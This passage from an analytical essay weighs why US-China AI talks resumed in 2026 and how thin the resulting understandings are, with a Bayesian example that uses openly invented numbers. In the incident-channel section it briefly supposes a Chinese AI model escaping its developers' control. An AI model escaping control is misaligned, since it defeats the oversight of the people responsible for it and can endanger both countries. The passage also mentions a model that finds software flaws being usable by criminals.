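If race framing stayed roughly constant, something else probably explains why the dialogue resumed in 2026 and not in 2025. Mythos is the most obvious candidate. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they made a deal on fentanyl but did not restart the AI talks. They agreed to restart them at their next meeting, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. Bessent also mentioned Mythos in the interview where he explained the talks, and Geopolitechs had already published an article on whether the model was reviving the dialogue.

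The comparison is imperfect, because a three-day state visit leaves more room for new subjects than a short meeting abroad. According to DigiChina, people had also expected deals from the visit for months, so the visit was not a response to Mythos. Without Mythos, the presidents would still have met in Beijing and might have announced some form of AI talks to fill out the list of results. But they would have had less reason to, since the Trump administration had shown little interest in the subject until then.

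Mythos frightened officials because a model that finds software flaws could help criminals or terrorists attack both countries, and Bessent singled out this danger in May. Neither government has to slow down to protect its models from thieves, and a country that wants to win the race has its own reasons to protect them. That makes this a much easier subject for rivals than limits on what their laboratories may build. In Geneva, by contrast, the Americans had wanted to talk about runaway AI.

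By September American companies were alarmed too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a security risk. Sam Altman also slowed some of OpenAI's work, saying, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." In the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing threat warnings. Altman and other executives attended the state dinner for Xi. Their companies, which had helped spread race framing in Washington, were now also warning of shared danger.

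Beijing may have wanted the talks mainly for trade reasons. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), China's aims in May were to extend the trade-war truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. The September summit extended the truce, confirmed plans to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and produced a promise to buy American coal. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo called the AI dialogue integral to a constructive relationship with Washington. This resembles how Beijing treated climate talks and suggests that China might suspend the dialogue if the relationship soured.

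If Beijing hoped that AI talks would ease the chip export controls, it was disappointed in November. It had complained about the controls at the Geneva talks, but in 2026 it kept talking while they remained in force. This is some evidence against the theory that the controls made agreement impossible. However, the Trump administration had loosened some of them by then, and none of the understandings limited Chinese AI. Beijing might still refuse a deeper agreement until it can buy better chips.

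The presidents' personal relationship was also unusually warm. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that their countries would never fall out while the two of them were in charge. They remained friendly despite a scandal over alleged Chinese spying that led to Nvidia's chief executive losing his job. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless, and Bessent said they did not come up at the meeting.

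This warmth makes 2026 harder to use as a test. Race framing about AI continued, but American leaders were much friendlier towards China overall than Biden's officials had been. Someone who thinks threat language prevents agreements could say that there was less of it in 2026, and that the agreements followed. This reply doesn't help the narrower claim that race framing prevents agreements, because Trump praised Xi and talked about beating China in the same interviews. He seems to see the race more as a contest between companies and power stations than as a struggle with an enemy.

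### How deep the understandings are

Judged by how much they changed what the two governments do, all the understandings of 2026 are thin so far.

| | What the governments undertook | Known change in conduct | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: government dialogue | To hold talks on AI | One round of talks in September | Thin |
| September: standing dialogue | To keep exchanging views | Next session unconfirmed | Thin |
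| September: incident channel | To set up a way of contacting each other about AI incidents | None known | Thin, but could deepen |
| November: military AI | To keep humans involved in major military action, by the American account | None known | Thin, and unconfirmed by Beijing |

The incident channel has the most potential. The 1963 hotline was easy to accept partly because neither side could gain by breaking it, but a government could gain by hiding an AI accident. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control, reporting this to Washington would reveal a weakness in China's most advanced technology, and the United States would face the same problem in reporting to Beijing. A rule that required prompt reports, with some penalty for silence, would therefore be fairly deep. It would also be hard to verify, because either government can test the line by sending a message but can't tell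 from silence whether the other has had an accident.

Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident channel only helps once something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a small step in that direction. Common requirements would be a much deeper commitment, because they could delay a release that a company or government wanted. Trump's opposition to global rules makes such requirements unlikely for now.

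The military understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in other ways. The Lima statement required human "control", while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", a standard an officer might meet by approving whatever the machine recommends. Both governments also put the Lima statement in writing.

### A worked example with invented numbers

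Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, can show how much the events of 2026 should change anyone's mind about the blocking claim. The three hypotheses are the total version of the claim, the partial version, and "no difference", meaning that the governments would have made the same choices without race framing.

For each hypothesis H and the evidence E, the rule is

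P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all three hypotheses. Here the evidence is that the two governments reached thin agreements on AI while race rhetoric continued.

Suppose someone starts by thinking the three hypotheses are equally likely. They judge the probability of the evidence to be 0.05 if the total version is true, 0.40 if the partial version is true and 0.50 if framing makes no difference. These numbers are made up to show how the rule works. The 0.05 is above zero because some of the understandings might be misreported or empty.

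Since the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and each result is simply that hypothesis's share of 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.95:

- Total: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5%
- Partial: 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 42%
- No difference: 0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 53%

The evidence nearly eliminates the total version, reducing its probability from 33% to 5%. The other two versions started level and end only 11 points apart, because the evidence is about equally likely under both. We would expect thin agreements if race framing keeps them thin, but also if rivalry, chip disputes and the difficulty of verification are enough to keep them thin without it.

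Other numbers give other results:

| What changes | Starting beliefs (total / partial / no difference) | Probability of the evidence under each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.05 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 5% / 42% / 53% |
| More doubt about whether the agreements are real | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.15 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 14% / 38% / 48% |
| Mythos would have produced thin agreements in almost any case | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.05 / 0.80 / 0.85 | 3% / 47% / 50% |
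| The partial version predicts thin agreements better | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.05 / 0.50 / 0.40 | 5% / 53% / 42% |
| A firm believer in the total version | 80% / 10% / 10% | 0.05 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 31% / 31% / 38% |
| Someone who already favours the partial version | 10% / 60% / 30% | 0.05 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 1% / 61% / 38% |

The total version does badly on every row, and even someone who started 80% sure of it would end at 31%. The order of the other two versions depends on small judgements that nobody can check. Swapping 0.40 and 0.50 would reverse it, and this would be reasonable because, if race framing made no difference, a shock as large as Mythos might have had some chance of producing a deep agreement. A year of only thin agreements would then be a little more surprising.

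The May, September and November understandings are together not much more informative than one, because the same two presidents reached them all after the same shock, and each summit built on the one before. It would therefore also be a mistake to apply the rule once for each understanding. Doing so with the original numbers would leave the total version with less than 0.1% and put "no difference" ahead of the partial version by 66% to 34%.

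Race framing continued in 2026, so the record still has no year without it for comparison. More agreements reached during a race would further discredit the idea that such agreements are impossible, but they would not show how many there would have been without race framing.

The alert channel is hard to exclude from agreements on AI risk because it is specifically for AI incidents. A defender of the total version could still say that the channel, the talks and the unwritten promise are too slight to count. But anyone who counts only deep agreements accepts that governments can reach slight ones, and so is defending the partial version.

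### How the partial version survives

People who hold the partial version can argue that 2026 largely fits it. The two governments held no official talks on AI between May 2024 and September 2026, and it took an alarming new model to restart them. On this view, the shock temporarily overcame the obstacle, and two governments less attached to winning would not have needed it.

They can also point out that everything the two governments agreed to is compatible with racing as fast as possible. The governments can warn each other about accidents, exchange testing methods and keep officers involved in military decisions without delaying any model. They left out guardrails, which would have slowed development and which Trump was reluctant to add because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Race framing makes a lead seem more valuable, so it should obstruct agreements that would slow development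 but not those that wouldn't, and this matches what happened in 2026.

This is a good reply, and the events of 2026 do not refute it. But a realist would predict the same pattern, because a real rivalry also makes agreements that require major concessions harder to reach than those that require minor ones. The long gap has other explanations too, such as the dislike of managing AI that Sullivan saw in Trump's team. To strengthen their argument, defenders of the partial version would need a case where threat narratives changed the outcome, such as that of an American official who wanted common testing rules but dropped them for fear of looking soft on China.
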